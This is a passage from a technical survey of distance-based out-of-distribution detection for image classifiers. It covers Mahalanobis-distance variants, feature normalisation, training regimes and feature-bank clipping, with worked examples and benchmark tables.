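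Having more examples than features doesn't guarantee a good covariance estimate either. In *Out-of-distribution Detection in High-dimensional Data Using Mahalanobis Distance*, Maciejewski, Walkowiak and Szyc (2022) simulated a single class with 2,000 independent features. With the exact covariance, a typical example has an unsquared distance of about 45 (the square root of 2,000). When they estimated the covariance from 5,000 examples, new examples of the same class were much farther from the mean than the training examples, and the detector could recognise an OOD input only if its distance exceeded about 62. With 20,000 examples, this limit fell to about 50.

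The training examples don't reveal this error. Their average squared distance from their own class means always equals the number of features, however poor the estimate is, because the covariance is computed from the same examples. A threshold based on these distances would reject too many new ID inputs, so the builder needs held-out examples to set it.

In a harder simulation, Maciejewski and colleagues used two classes with a shared covariance, again in 2,000 dimensions. With 1,000 training examples per class, the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of about 0.5, no better than guessing. A method that compares the density around an input with the density around its neighbours scored above 0.8 on the same data. With 10,000 examples per class, the Mahalanobis distance nearly matched that method. The smaller training set is an extreme case, because 2,000 examples are too few to estimate an invertible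 covariance in 2,000 dimensions, whereas ImageNet has more than 600 training images per feature. The problem is more relevant to specialised classifiers with a few thousand training images.

A developer with little data can simplify the covariance further by ignoring how features vary together, or by using plain Euclidean distance to the class means. Maciejewski and colleagues compared these options on CIFAR networks and found that none was always best, and that the simpler distances beat the full Mahalanobis distance on some benchmarks.

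### Near-OOD inputs and the relative Mahalanobis distance

The Mahalanobis distance sums contributions from every direction in feature space, including directions that don't help distinguish unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones. *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection* (Ren, Fort and colleagues, 2021) examined a network trained on CIFAR-100 and tested on CIFAR-10, a near-OOD dataset. Along the 120 directions in which the training features varied most, CIFAR-10 images were farther from the class means than CIFAR-100 images were. Along the remaining directions, the two groups were about equally far from the means, and those directions added enough to the total distance to obscure the difference.

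A simulation in the paper shows this effect with 1,024 independent features, each with a standard deviation of 0.25. Only one feature carries information about the class. It centres on −1 for one known class and 1 for the other, and on −3 or 3 for OOD inputs. An OOD input at 3 is eight standard deviations from the nearest class mean, which adds 64 to its squared distance. Each of the other 1,023 features adds 1 on average to the squared distance of every input, and their total has a standard deviation of about 45. The informative feature would separate known from OOD inputs perfectly on its own, but with all 1,024 features the AUROC is 0.831.

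Ren and colleagues remove the shared part by subtraction. They fit one more Gaussian to all the training features without regard to class, with mean μ₀ and covariance S₀, and define d₀(x) as the distance to it. The relative Mahalanobis distance is:

D_rel(x) = min over j of [d_j(x) − d₀(x)]

In the simulation, the 1,023 uninformative features have the same distribution in every class, so their contributions to d_j and d₀ are almost equal and largely cancel. The informative feature has a variance of 1.0625 when the classes are pooled. It contributes 64 − 9/1.0625 = 55.5 to d_j − d₀ for an OOD input at 3, and 0 − 1/1.0625 = −0.9 for a familiar input at its class mean. The AUROC rises to 1.

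The improvement on real networks was smaller and depended on how the network was trained. The table gives AUROC. The task in the DNA test is to tell whether a short bacterial sequence comes from one of ten known classes or one of 60 others.

| Network | Test | Mahalanobis | Relative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained from scratch | CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10 | 0.749 | 0.810 |
| Trained from scratch | CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 | 0.885 | 0.897 |
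| Trained from scratch | Bacterial DNA | 0.531 | 0.690 |
| ViT-B/16, pre-trained only | CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10 | 0.672 | 0.799 |
| ViT-B/16, fine-tuned | CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10 | 0.944 | 0.931 |

On the three networks trained from scratch, the plain distance did worse than the maximum softmax probability, while the relative distance did better by 0.4 to 2.5 points of AUROC. After fine-tuning, the advantage mostly disappeared. Ren and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning removes features that don't help distinguish the classes, which would leave little for the subtraction to cancel. On the DNA test, however, the relative distance still scored higher after fine-tuning, at 0.720 against 0.559.

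The DNA network also shows that out-of-distribution detection can get worse as classification improves. Between training steps 50,000 and 500,000, its test accuracy rose from 82.20% to 85.71%, but the AUROC of the plain distance fell from 0.662 to 0.531. The AUROC of the relative distance improved along with the accuracy and then levelled off.

The low-variance directions could be dropped if they only added noise, but the right cutoff differs between networks. Ren and colleagues tried dropping them on CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10. Keeping the top 76 directions gave an AUROC of 0.797, close to that of the relative distance, but they chose 76 by trying every possible cutoff on the test data. In *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection*, Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz (2026) found a pre-trained vision transformer whose detection relied mainly on its low-variance directions. They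 also confirmed, on a broader set of networks, that the relative distance helps most when a network has been pre-trained but not fine-tuned on the ID classes.

Besides subtraction, another correction is to adjust the covariance dynamically instead of fixing it in advance, as *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection via Dynamic Covariance Calibration* (2025) does. On four near-OOD tests with ResNet-18, this lowered the plain distance's average FPR95 from 73.30% to 62.48%, and it also improved the relative distance.

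### Where the Gaussian model fails

Müller and Hein investigated why the Mahalanobis distance works well on some ImageNet networks and badly on others of similar accuracy. With SwinV2-B, a transformer that classifies 87.1% of ImageNet images correctly, the distance had an FPR95 of 58.2% on NINCO, a set of OOD photographs screened to exclude ImageNet objects. With a ViT-B/16, which had a lower accuracy of 84.5%, the FPR95 was 31.3%.

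The method assumes that the features of each class follow a Gaussian distribution and that all classes have the same covariance. Müller and Hein tested both assumptions on the training features.

One check of the Gaussian assumption compared the lengths of real feature vectors with those of artificial ones drawn from the fitted Gaussians. In a Gaussian with about a thousand dimensions, chance variations largely average out, so vectors from one class should all have nearly the same length. The artificial vectors had almost constant lengths within each class, but the real SwinV2-B features varied far more, both within and between classes, and some were extremely long. Plots along individual directions also showed many more extreme values than a Gaussian would produce.

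One check of the shared covariance measures how far each class's variance departs from the shared variance, as a squared proportion averaged over directions and classes. A value of 0 would mean perfect agreement. SwinV2-B scored 0.26, a typical deviation of about 51%, and ViT-B/16 scored 0.05, or about 22%.

A poor fit also affects which familiar inputs the detector rejects. At a threshold that accepts 95% of ImageNet's 50,000 test images, it rejects 2,500. If every image had the same chance of rejection, about 920 of the 1,000 classes would have at least one image rejected. With SwinV2-B, the rejected images came from only 634 classes, so the errors were concentrated in some classes.

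### Why short feature vectors pass as familiar

On SwinV2-B, inputs with longer feature vectors had larger Mahalanobis distances, whether they were ID or OOD. Müller and Hein tested whether length itself was responsible by rescaling the features of the OOD images in NINCO without changing their direction. The detector flagged every image when they doubled the length and accepted every image as ID when they halved it. It also accepted them all at shorter lengths, including zero, where all the images have identical features.

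A vector of zeros can pass as familiar under this formula. Its squared distance to class j is μ_jᵀ S⁻¹ μ_j, so it passes if at least one class mean is close enough to the origin. The acceptance threshold grows with the number of features. SwinV2-B computes 1,024 features, so its training examples have an average squared distance of 1,024 from their own class means, made up of small deviations in every direction. A threshold that accepts 95% of familiar inputs will normally be higher. The zero vector has none of these deviations, only its offset from the class mean, so it will normally pass if that offset is below about 32 (the square root of 1,024) for any of the 1,000 classes. Müller and Hein attribute the link between a feature vector's length and its distance to the large differences in average length between classes, which place some class means much nearer the origin than others.

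Their remedy, Mahalanobis++, applies the same L2 normalisation as the kNN detector before computing the means, the covariance and the distances, so no vector can lie near the origin. For SwinV2-B, the mismatch between class variances fell from 0.26 to 0.12, the distribution along individual directions came closer to a Gaussian, and the rejected ID images came from 728 classes instead of 634. Janiak and colleagues generalise the normalisation by dividing each vector by an adjustable power of its length.

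### Results on 44 networks

Müller and Hein compared the scores on 44 publicly available ImageNet networks and five OOD datasets, two near-OOD and three far-OOD. The table shows FPR95 averaged over the networks.

| Score | Near-OOD | Far-OOD | All five datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 65.6% | 44.0% | 52.7% |
| kNN distance | 69.5% | 35.1% | 48.9% |
| Mahalanobis | 62.5% | 29.1% | 42.5% |
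| Relative Mahalanobis | 58.8% | 30.5% | 41.8% |
| Mahalanobis++ | 52.9% | 23.0% | 34.9% |
| Relative Mahalanobis with normalisation | 53.3% | 29.3% | 38.9% |

Normalisation lowered the average by 7.6 points, while the relative distance lowered it by only 0.7. The relative distance helped with near-OOD inputs, as intended, but did slightly worse on far-OOD ones, probably because an input far from every class is also far from the pooled Gaussian, so the subtraction removes some of the evidence. Once the features are normalised, the relative distance has no advantage even on near-OOD inputs. Near-OOD detection remains poor, since even the best average in the table means accepting more than half of the unfamiliar images.

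The averages conceal large differences between networks. The next table gives FPR95 over all five datasets for six of them.

| Network | Mahalanobis | Mahalanobis++ | kNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, contrastive training | 95.5% | 44.5% | 47.0% |
| SwinV2-B | 41.6% | 26.7% | 40.0% |
| ViT-B/16, "augreg2" | 54.2% | 38.2% | 47.5% |
| ResNet-50, ordinary training | 49.5% | 52.0% | 67.8% |
| ViT-B/16, "augreg" | 25.7% | 28.3% | 54.3% |
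| ViT-L/16, "augreg" | 21.0% | 23.9% | 50.6% |

Normalisation helped the contrastively trained ResNet-50 the most. Without it, the detector was no better than guessing, as Sun and colleagues had found for the kNN distance on a network of the same kind. Contrastive training compares only the directions of vectors, which probably leaves feature length free to vary. SwinV2-B also improved greatly, and on NINCO alone its FPR95 fell from 58.2% to 31.3%.

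Normalisation helped all but three of the 44 networks. Two of the three are vision transformers trained with augreg, a combination of altered training images and measures against overfitting. Their features already had fairly constant lengths and matched the Gaussian model well, so there was little to correct. This benefit of augreg training is easily lost. The augreg2 network started from the same kind of pre-trained network but was fine-tuned differently, and its feature lengths varied widely. Its FPR95 without normalisation was twice that of the augreg ViT-B/16.

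The third is the ordinary ResNet-50, whose overall figure combines two opposite effects. Normalisation lowered its FPR95 on near-OOD datasets from 75.5% to 65.4% but raised it on far-OOD datasets from 32.2% to 43.0%. For this network, feature length evidently helped to identify plainly different images.

Müller and Hein tested eight networks on CIFAR-100, and normalisation reduced their average FPR95 from 52.52% to 44.13%. The three convolutional networks trained from scratch stayed between 68% and 75%, so a better distance couldn't compensate for their poor features.

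### Synthetic images that should be easy

Before Mahalanobis++, the Mahalanobis distance often accepted images that a person would reject at a glance. *In or Out?* introduced 17 kinds of synthetic image as basic tests, including plain black and single-colour images. A detector fails a test if it accepts at least 10% of the images at the usual threshold. Müller and Hein attribute many of the failures to feature length, because an image with little variation tends to produce weak activations throughout the network and therefore a short feature vector, which the unnormalised distance accepts.

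Normalisation eliminated the detector's test failures on three selected networks that had been pre-trained on large datasets. Without it, the detector failed 5 of the 17 tests on a ConvNeXtV2, 10 on SwinV2-B and 14 on a ViT pre-trained with CLIP, a method that learns from images and their captions.

Their full results for 39 networks are less favourable. Normalisation reduced the average number of failures per network from 9.1 to 3.3, but 20 networks still failed at least one test. A ConvNeXt-B trained only on ImageNet went from 16 failures to 15, and a DeiT3-B, a transformer also trained only on ImageNet, went from 14 to 15. Feature length therefore can't fully explain the failures, since these images also produce features that point in familiar directions. Of the 19 networks that passed every test after normalisation, 17 had been pre-trained on a dataset larger than the standard ImageNet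 collection.

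## Choosing a network whose features suit distance scoring

A distance score can work well on one network and badly on another of similar accuracy, as the results for SwinV2-B and ViT-B/16 showed. Developers who can choose among several networks, or train a new one, can often improve detection more that way than by refining the distance formula.

### The training loss

Ordinary training uses the cross-entropy loss, which is low when the network gives the correct class a high probability. Two images of the same class can both have a low loss despite quite different features, as long as both produce the right logits. Supervised contrastive training pulls the features of images from the same class together and pushes those of different classes apart. It compares the directions of features, as a kNN detector with normalised features does, so it shapes the distances that the detector measures.

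Sun and colleagues trained networks both ways, using a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 for ImageNet. The table gives average FPR95. The Mahalanobis figures under contrastive training come from SSD+, a detector that also uses Mahalanobis distance.

| Training data | Score | Ordinary training | Contrastive training |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | kNN | 29.15% | 11.07% |
| CIFAR-10 | Mahalanobis | 37.94% | 16.52% |
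| ImageNet | kNN | 54.68% | 38.47% |
| ImageNet | Mahalanobis | 87.43% | 63.24% |

Contrastive training helped both scores on both datasets, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the loss function. On CIFAR-10, the contrastive network trained for 500 passes through the data and the ordinary network for 100. The contrastive networks were also more accurate, by 0.9 points on CIFAR-10 and 4.0 on ImageNet.

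The gain also depended on the OOD images. With the ImageNet networks, the kNN detector's FPR95 fell from 59.77% to 30.18% on iNaturalist but rose from 10.90% to 15.55% on textures. Near-OOD inputs remained difficult, and the detector on the contrastive CIFAR-10 network still accepted 38.83% of CIFAR-100 images.

### Neural collapse and the case for compact classes

Sun and colleagues link the improvement to more compact classes. Ordinary training also makes classes compact if it continues long enough, a phenomenon known as neural collapse. Harun, Gallardo and Kanan (2025), in *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning*, describe four changes that occur together late in training:

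- The features of each class gather tightly around the class mean.
- The class means, measured from the average of all features, become equally long and spread out at equal angles.
- The last layer's weights for each class line up with that class's mean.
- The classifier in effect assigns each input to the nearest class mean.

With C classes, the cosine of the angle between any two class means approaches −1/(C − 1), as Wang, Qin and colleagues (2025) note in *BootOOD*. The limiting angle is about 96° for ten classes and just over 90° for a thousand.

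The circle example from the section on nearest neighbours shows why compact classes might help. One class had training vectors at 90°, 100° and 110°, and the detector wrongly accepted an unfamiliar input at 112°. Suppose further training halves the spread of both classes, so that these vectors move to 95°, 100° and 105°. A threshold of 0.175 now accepts all the training examples. The second-nearest neighbour of the input at 112° is still 12° away, a distance of 0.209, so the detector flags the input.

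This works only if training leaves the unfamiliar input where it was. If training also moves it halfway towards the class mean, to 106°, its distance falls to 0.105 and the detector still accepts it. Compactness therefore helps when familiar inputs move closer to their class means than unfamiliar ones do.

Harun and colleagues tested the effect of collapse on networks trained on 100 ImageNet classes. They kept the main network's features spread out and added two layers with fixed weights that encouraged collapse. They measured compactness as the spread within classes relative to the spread between them, so a lower value means tighter classes. On VGG17, a convolutional network, this measure fell from 2.175 in the main network to 0.393 in the added layers, and average FPR95 fell from 87.62% to 65.10%. A ResNet-18 and a small vision transformer showed the same pattern.

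However, these results are for the energy score, which uses logits, so they support distance scoring only indirectly. They also show that compactness alone doesn't ensure good detection. An unmodified VGG17 had tighter classes than the main network in the new design (0.766 against 2.175) but a higher FPR95 (94.92% against 87.62%). With one added layer, the classes were slightly tighter than with two, but FPR95 was 22 points higher.

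Collapse also makes features less useful for other tasks. When Harun and colleagues trained new classifiers on the VGG17 features to recognise the classes in the OOD datasets, the error rate was 66.36% with the collapsed features and 41.85% with the others. Some of the information lost through collapse might have helped to identify unfamiliar inputs. This risk is greatest for classifiers trained on a single visual domain, which a later section covers.

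### When forcing compactness hurts

Ray (2026), in *Don't Collapse Your Features*, tested compactness more directly with CenterLoss, a penalty on the distance between an image's features and the centre of its class. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, CenterLoss tripled the ratio of between-class to within-class spread, from 2.5 to 7.5, and raised accuracy slightly, from 93.11% to 93.40%. But OOD detection got worse on all three test sets, as the AUROC scores in the table show.

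| OOD inputs | Without CenterLoss | With CenterLoss |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN house numbers | 0.9372 | 0.9163 |
| 50 CIFAR-100 classes | 0.9079 | 0.8955 |
| Random noise | 1.0000 | 0.9980 |
| Average | 0.9483 | 0.9366 |

Ray suggests two explanations. The penalty may shrink the space between classes, leaving less room for unfamiliar inputs to stand out. It may also concentrate the remaining variance in a few directions, which makes the covariance matrix harder to invert reliably. The experiment didn't test either explanation.

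The evidence is limited, partly because Ray trained the version without CenterLoss only once. Five runs with CenterLoss gave average AUROCs between 0.9209 and 0.9448, with a standard deviation of 0.0085, so the gap of 0.0117 is only about 1.4 standard deviations. The single run without CenterLoss did beat all five, which makes a real effect plausible. The detector also used a small additional network, which Ray had trained on SVHN images and noise, to combine the Mahalanobis distance with two other signals, so its score wasn't based on distance alone.

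The finding is consistent with the benefit of contrastive training, because CenterLoss only pulls each class together, while contrastive training also pushes classes apart. Even training that does both can leave classes overlapping. In *Learning with Adaptive Prototype Manifolds for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Peng, Zhou and colleagues (2026) examined PALM, which trains a network to gather each class around several learned reference points. With six points for each of the 100 classes in CIFAR-100, 55 pairs of points from different classes lay in almost the same direction. These overlaps involved 9.17% of the points and occurred between similar classes, such as leopards and tigers. Peng and colleagues therefore choose the number of points separately for each class.

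### Similar accuracy, different detection

Janiak and colleagues found that a network's accuracy is a poor guide to how well it detects OOD inputs. They tested 21 vision transformers with ImageNet as the familiar data and five OOD datasets. The table gives average FPR95 for some of the networks. ImageNet-21k is a larger image collection than ImageNet, with about 21,000 classes.

| Network | ImageNet accuracy | kNN | Mahalanobis |
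|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L, ImageNet-21k then ImageNet | 83.6% | 34.3% | 25.3% |
| DeiT3, ImageNet only | 83.5% | 47.5% | 43.3% |
| MAE, fine-tuned on ImageNet | 83.5% | 44.4% | 43.5% |
| BEiTv2, fine-tuned on ImageNet | 85.5% | 42.6% | 40.2% |
| ViT-B, ImageNet-21k then ImageNet | 78.5% | 47.7% | 35.7% |
| ViT-B, ImageNet only | 77.1% | 50.0% | 45.7% |

The first two networks differ by 0.1 points in accuracy but by 18 points in FPR95 with the Mahalanobis distance. BEiTv2 is the most accurate network in the table, yet the Mahalanobis distance works better on the ViT-B pre-trained on ImageNet-21k, which is 7 points less accurate.

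ViT-L is larger than DeiT3 and had more pre-training, so comparing them can't separate the effects of size and pre-training. Comparisons between networks of the same size suggest that broader pre-training usually helps. It lowered the Mahalanobis FPR95 by 10 points for the two ViT-B networks in the table. For DeiT3, it lowered the FPR95 from 47.5% to 37.0% with kNN and from 43.3% to 37.6% with Mahalanobis. One exception is EVA02, another transformer, which did slightly worse with both scores when its training included an extra stage on ImageNet-21k labels.

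Fine-tuning on the familiar classes often matters as much as pre-training. For the ViT-B pre-trained on ImageNet-21k, fine-tuning on ImageNet lowered the Mahalanobis distance's FPR95 from 53.2% to 35.7%. For EVA02, it fell from 53.4% to 37.6%. But DINOv2, which learned its features without class labels, reached 33.8% without fine-tuning.

### Predicting detection from familiar data

Janiak and colleagues found that the product of two measures, both computable from familiar data alone, tracks the performance of the Mahalanobis distance and its variants across networks.

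One is local intrinsic dimensionality (LID), which estimates how many dimensions the features fill in the neighbourhood of a point. If r_j is the distance from a point to its j-th nearest neighbour, then:

LID = −1 / [average of ln(r_j / r_k) for j = 1 to k]

Janiak and colleagues set k to 50 and average the result over familiar images. If the 50 distances grow in proportion to 1, 2, 3 and so on, as they would along a line, the formula gives 1.06. If they grow in proportion to the square roots of these numbers, as they would on a flat surface, it gives 2.12.

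The other measure, |s|, describes how unevenly the features vary within classes. The builder finds the principal directions of the within-class covariance matrix S, orders their variances from largest to smallest, and fits a straight line to the logarithms, whose steepness is |s|. If each direction has 1% less variance than the one before, |s| is about 0.01, and multiplying it by a LID of 20 gives about 0.2. Networks with a lower product tended to have a lower FPR95.

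The slope matters because the Mahalanobis distance weights each direction according to its variance. When variances are very uneven, familiar inputs at the same Euclidean distance from their class mean can receive very different scores. This spread can raise the threshold needed to accept 95% of familiar inputs, which lets in more unfamiliar ones.

Janiak and colleagues confirmed part of this mechanism by splitting the score into the squared length of an input's offset from the class mean and a factor that depends only on the offset's direction. When they rotated the offsets at random, the lengths stayed the same but the variability of the direction factor changed greatly. When they made every offset divide among the principal directions in the same proportions, that variability disappeared.

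The role of LID is less clear. Janiak and colleagues argue that when features vary along few local dimensions, detection needs very compact classes, whereas more dimensions give unfamiliar inputs more ways to differ. That argument is a reason to consider the two measures together, but it doesn't explain why their product should be low. They also treat a steep slope as a sign of compact classes, which would suggest that a higher |s| is better. So the product is better supported as an observed correlation than as an explanation of what makes features suitable.

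### Adjusting feature length with radial scaling

The same measures can help tune a network's features after training, by setting the power β in the adjustable normalisation that Janiak and colleagues propose:

φ_β(z) = z / ‖z‖^β

Dividing a feature vector z by ‖z‖^β keeps its direction and changes its length to ‖z‖^(1−β). A β of 0 leaves the features unchanged, and a β of 1 is ordinary L2 normalisation. If two vectors have lengths 5 and 20, β = 0.5 changes them to 2.24 and 4.47, so the longer one is twice as long instead of four times. With β = −1, the lengths become 25 and 400, which exaggerates the difference. With β = 2, they become 0.2 and 0.05, which reverses the order.

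The best β varied widely between networks and OOD datasets, so Janiak and colleagues choose it for each network from familiar data alone:

1. Apply each β from −2 to 2, in steps of 0.25, to the features.
2. For each β, recompute the LID and the slope on held-out training images, and multiply them.
3. Average the products at the two ends of the range.
4. Choose the β between the ends whose product is farthest from this average, whether above or below it.
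5. Refit the class means and covariance to the features scaled with the chosen β.

For example, if the products at the ends are 2 and 4, their average is 3. A peak of 7 between the ends is farther from 3 than a dip to 2, so the rule selects the β at the peak.

Within a single network, the product usually rises to a peak as β changes, so the rule usually selects a high product. Across networks, however, a low product predicted better detection. Janiak and colleagues acknowledge that the relationship across networks need not hold within one, and they offer a theory based on how much the scores of familiar inputs vary. But when they approximated this variability from measures of familiar data, the approximation had a median rank correlation of only 0.54 with the actual variability. The correlation also differed greatly between networks, so the main argument for the rule is its results.

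Over the 21 networks, the average FPR95 was 40.4% for the plain Mahalanobis distance, 37.6% for Mahalanobis++ and 37.2% for radial scaling with the chosen β. Radial scaling did better than both alternatives on ten networks, matched the better one on four and did worse than the better one on seven. Its largest gain over Mahalanobis++ was on EVA02 without fine-tuning, where FPR95 fell from 44.6% to 40.6%. On a larger, fine-tuned EVA02, it did worse than both alternatives, with an FPR95 of 40.2% compared with 37.0% for the plain distance.

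A builder who knew which of the two fixed options, normalising or not, was better for each network would average 37.3%. The rule mainly helps by making this choice about as well, on average, without OOD data, and it adds little beyond that.

### Other comparisons of training regimes

Janiak and colleagues compared networks that differed in several ways at once. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) isolates the effect of training by testing 56 versions of a ResNet-50, all trained on ImageNet but with different procedures, using 21 detectors and eight OOD datasets. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), discussing these results in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, report that no detector was best for every version. Average AUROC rose with accuracy up to the original ResNet-50 training procedure, then fell slightly for procedures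 that gained further accuracy through strong regularisation, such as training on blends of two images. Accuracy can therefore help rule out poor networks but not rank good ones. These averages cover many kinds of detector, so they don't show which training procedure is best for distance scores.

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier used neural collapse to predict which detectors suit a network. They took eight measurements of collapse on the training data and found that networks with similar measurements tended to have similar detector rankings. Detectors that rely on class means or decision boundaries did better when collapse was stronger.

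For each detector, they then trained a simple statistical model to predict from the eight measurements whether that detector would be among the best. The training results came from VGG-13, a convolutional network, and they applied the models to ResNet-18 networks without using any OOD data for those networks. Compared with always using the strongest single detector, the predicted shortlists reduced the shortfall from the best possible detector by 55–80%. This overstates the practical benefit because the calculation assumes the best detector on each shortlist is used, and a builder without OOD data would still have to decide which one that is. The method also needs a collection of networks whose OOD results are already known.

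### Large pretrained encoders without labels

The detector can take its features from a separate pre-trained network, or encoder, whose weights stay fixed, rather than from the classifier. Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil (2026) tested this in *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning*, using a Mahalanobis distance that needs no class labels. They fitted a single mean and covariance to all the familiar features, much like the pooled Gaussian in the relative Mahalanobis distance.

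The method was applied to three sizes of DINOv3, an image encoder. The near-OOD column shows the average result on NINCO and another difficult dataset, with 200 ImageNet classes as the familiar data. The figures are AUROC.

| Encoder | CIFAR-10 against SVHN | CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-200, near-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 small | 0.997 | 0.864 | 0.707 |
| DINOv3 base | 0.990 | 0.923 | 0.797 |
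| DINOv3 large | 0.983 | 0.970 | 0.887 |

Larger encoders were much better at detecting near-OOD inputs, but slightly worse at detecting house numbers, which are easy to detect. The choice of detector mattered less as the encoder grew. Barkley and colleagues compared the distance with ReSCOPED, a more complex detector that trains another network to model the features locally. On the ImageNet near-OOD test, the gap between them shrank from 0.093 with the small encoder to 0.005 with the large one.

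Results on text were less consistent. On CLINC150, a set of user requests, detection with the Mahalanobis distance improved from 0.856 to 0.903 as the language model Qwen3 grew from 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. On a benchmark based on film reviews, it reached 0.951 with the largest Qwen3 model but 0.965 with BERT, a much older and smaller language model.

These results show that a fixed encoder does not always need fine-tuning, although EVA02 and ViT-B performed poorly without it. Barkley and colleagues caution that they tested only two kinds of detector and a limited range of shifts. Running a separate encoder adds computation for every input, and its features may not reflect which inputs are unfamiliar to the classifier.

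### A selection procedure that needs no OOD data

Taken together, the findings suggest the following procedure:

1. Keep only networks that are accurate enough for the task, and don't use small differences in accuracy to rank them.
2. Favour networks with broad pre-training, followed by fine-tuning on the familiar classes. When training from scratch, consider a supervised contrastive loss.
3. Compute the product of LID and |s| for each remaining transformer, using the same set of familiar images. Prefer a clearly lower product and treat close values as ties.
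4. Choose β with the radial scaling rule, or use ordinary L2 normalisation as a simpler default.
5. Fit the Mahalanobis distance to the scaled features. If class labels are unavailable, use a large fixed encoder with a single mean and covariance.

Step 3 works best for comparing networks with the same number of features. The slope measures the fall in log variance per direction, so spreading the same total fall over 1,024 directions instead of 512 halves |s|.

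Good evidence supports step 5's preference for the Mahalanobis distance for transformers trained on ImageNet. Mahalanobis++ had a lower average FPR95 than the kNN distance on all 21 networks that Janiak and colleagues tested. On *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026), a benchmark built from ImageNet's validation set, a detector from the Mahalanobis family was either the best of 21 or within 2.3 points of the best for every network.

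The procedure as a whole is less certain because its steps come from separate studies, none of which tested the full sequence. The evidence for the product comes from transformers with ImageNet as the familiar data, so it may not apply to convolutional networks or to specialised images such as medical scans. More fundamentally, measurements of familiar features can't show where unfamiliar inputs will fall.

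A network that does well on many OOD datasets can still fail on another. In the *Fi-ImageNet-1k* study, EVA02-L had the best results of any network on the datasets other than the study's new benchmark. With the best detector chosen for each dataset, its FPR95 averaged 21.2% on those datasets but was 65.0% on the new benchmark. No combination of network and detector had an FPR95 below 64.4% on the new benchmark.

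## Clipping extreme features in the bank

A builder can change the features in the bank after choosing a network. In a 2025 paper on feature bank enhancement, Liu and colleagues argue that some stored features make unfamiliar inputs harder to detect and that moving those features closer to the rest improves the score.

Most training features cluster around a common centre, but some lie far from it. Liu and colleagues call the two groups typical and extreme. In a single channel (one coordinate of the feature vector), they averaged the distances from each group to ID inputs and to near-OOD inputs. Typical features were closer to the ID inputs, as distance-based detection assumes, but extreme features were closer to the near-OOD inputs. An unfamiliar input can therefore lie close to an extreme feature and pass as familiar.

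### The procedure

Feature Bank Enhancement limits how far any stored value can lie from the average. It treats each dimension j of the feature vectors separately:

1. Compute the mean μ_j over all the stored vectors.
2. Compute the absolute deviation |z_ij − μ_j| of every stored value z_ij.
3. Find the λ-th percentile of these deviations and use it as the limit d_j.
4. Replace values above μ_j + d_j with μ_j + d_j, and values below μ_j − d_j with μ_j − d_j.
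5. Score new inputs against the clipped bank, leaving the inputs' own features unchanged.

The builder sets λ between 0 and 100. With λ = 95, the procedure clips the most extreme 5% of values in each dimension, whether or not they are true outliers. With λ = 100 it clips nothing, and with λ near 0 it moves almost every stored value close to the mean.

The procedure clips individual values, and this changes practically every vector in the bank, not just those from a small group of unusual images. A ResNet-50 computes 2,048 features, so with λ = 95 an average stored vector has about 102 clipped values.

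Clipping also changes the distances of familiar inputs, so the builder has to set the threshold again afterwards, preferably on held-out images.

### One channel worked by hand

Suppose eight stored examples have the values 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 3, 3 and 10 in one channel. Their mean is 3, and their absolute deviations are 2, 2, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0 and 7. With λ = 80, the limit is 2, so stored values must lie between 1 and 5. The first seven values stay the same and the 10 becomes 5.

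The table shows the distance from each of four new inputs to the nearest stored value. The detector accepts an input if this distance is at most 2.

| New input | Value | Distance before clipping | Distance after clipping | Decision after clipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar, typical value | 2.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | Accept |
| Unfamiliar, extreme value | 9 | 1 | 4 | Flag |
| Familiar, extreme value | 9 | 1 | 4 | Flag |
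| Unfamiliar, typical value | 2.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | Accept |

Before clipping, the detector accepts all four inputs. After clipping, it flags the unfamiliar input at 9, but also the familiar input at 9. It still accepts the unfamiliar input at 2.4 because clipping doesn't help detect unfamiliar inputs with typical values.

### The possible cost for rare familiar inputs

The stored value of 10 may come from a valid but rare example, such as a known object seen from an unusual angle. A new photograph from the same angle would then have a similar value, and clipping would remove the stored example that made it look familiar.

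Clipping could affect whole classes. The procedure computes one mean for the entire bank, and a typical ImageNet class supplies only about 0.1% of the stored vectors. If a channel responds strongly to one class and weakly to all others, any λ below about 99.9 will clip some of that class's values. New images of the class keep their high values, so they end up farther from the class's stored examples.

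This drawback follows from the arithmetic, but Liu and colleagues did not measure it. Their FPR95 figures can't show it directly, because the threshold is always set to accept 95% of ID inputs. If clipping pushed some ID inputs outwards, the threshold might have to rise, which would reduce the measured gain. Clipping could also concentrate the 5% of rejected ID inputs in a few classes without changing FPR95. A builder can check for this by comparing each class's rejection rate on held-out images before and after clipping.

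### Why a few outliers can't explain the whole effect

The worked example uses the distance to the nearest stored value. With k = 2, clipping doesn't change the distance for the input at 9, which stays at 6 because the second-nearest stored value is still 3. A single outlier matters even less for the kNN detector of Sun and colleagues, which uses k = 1,000 on ImageNet. Clipping can help such a detector only by slightly changing many vectors or by altering large groups of extreme examples that lie close together.

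The effect of clipping also depends on whether it comes before or after L2 normalisation. Clipping before normalising changes a vector's direction. For example, clipping the first value of a stored vector (10, 2) to 5 gives (5, 2), which changes its angle from about 11° to about 22°. An unfamiliar input that pointed in the original direction is now about 10° away. If the builder clips after normalising, the stored vectors no longer all have length 1, so ranking them by distance is no longer the same as ranking them by angle. Liu and colleagues don't specify the order.

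### Measured gains

Liu and colleagues tested clipping on a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. On iNaturalist, which they treat as near-OOD, clipping lowered the kNN detector's FPR95 from 30.40% to 24.75%. kNN improved the most of the four detectors they tried, on average over five OOD datasets.

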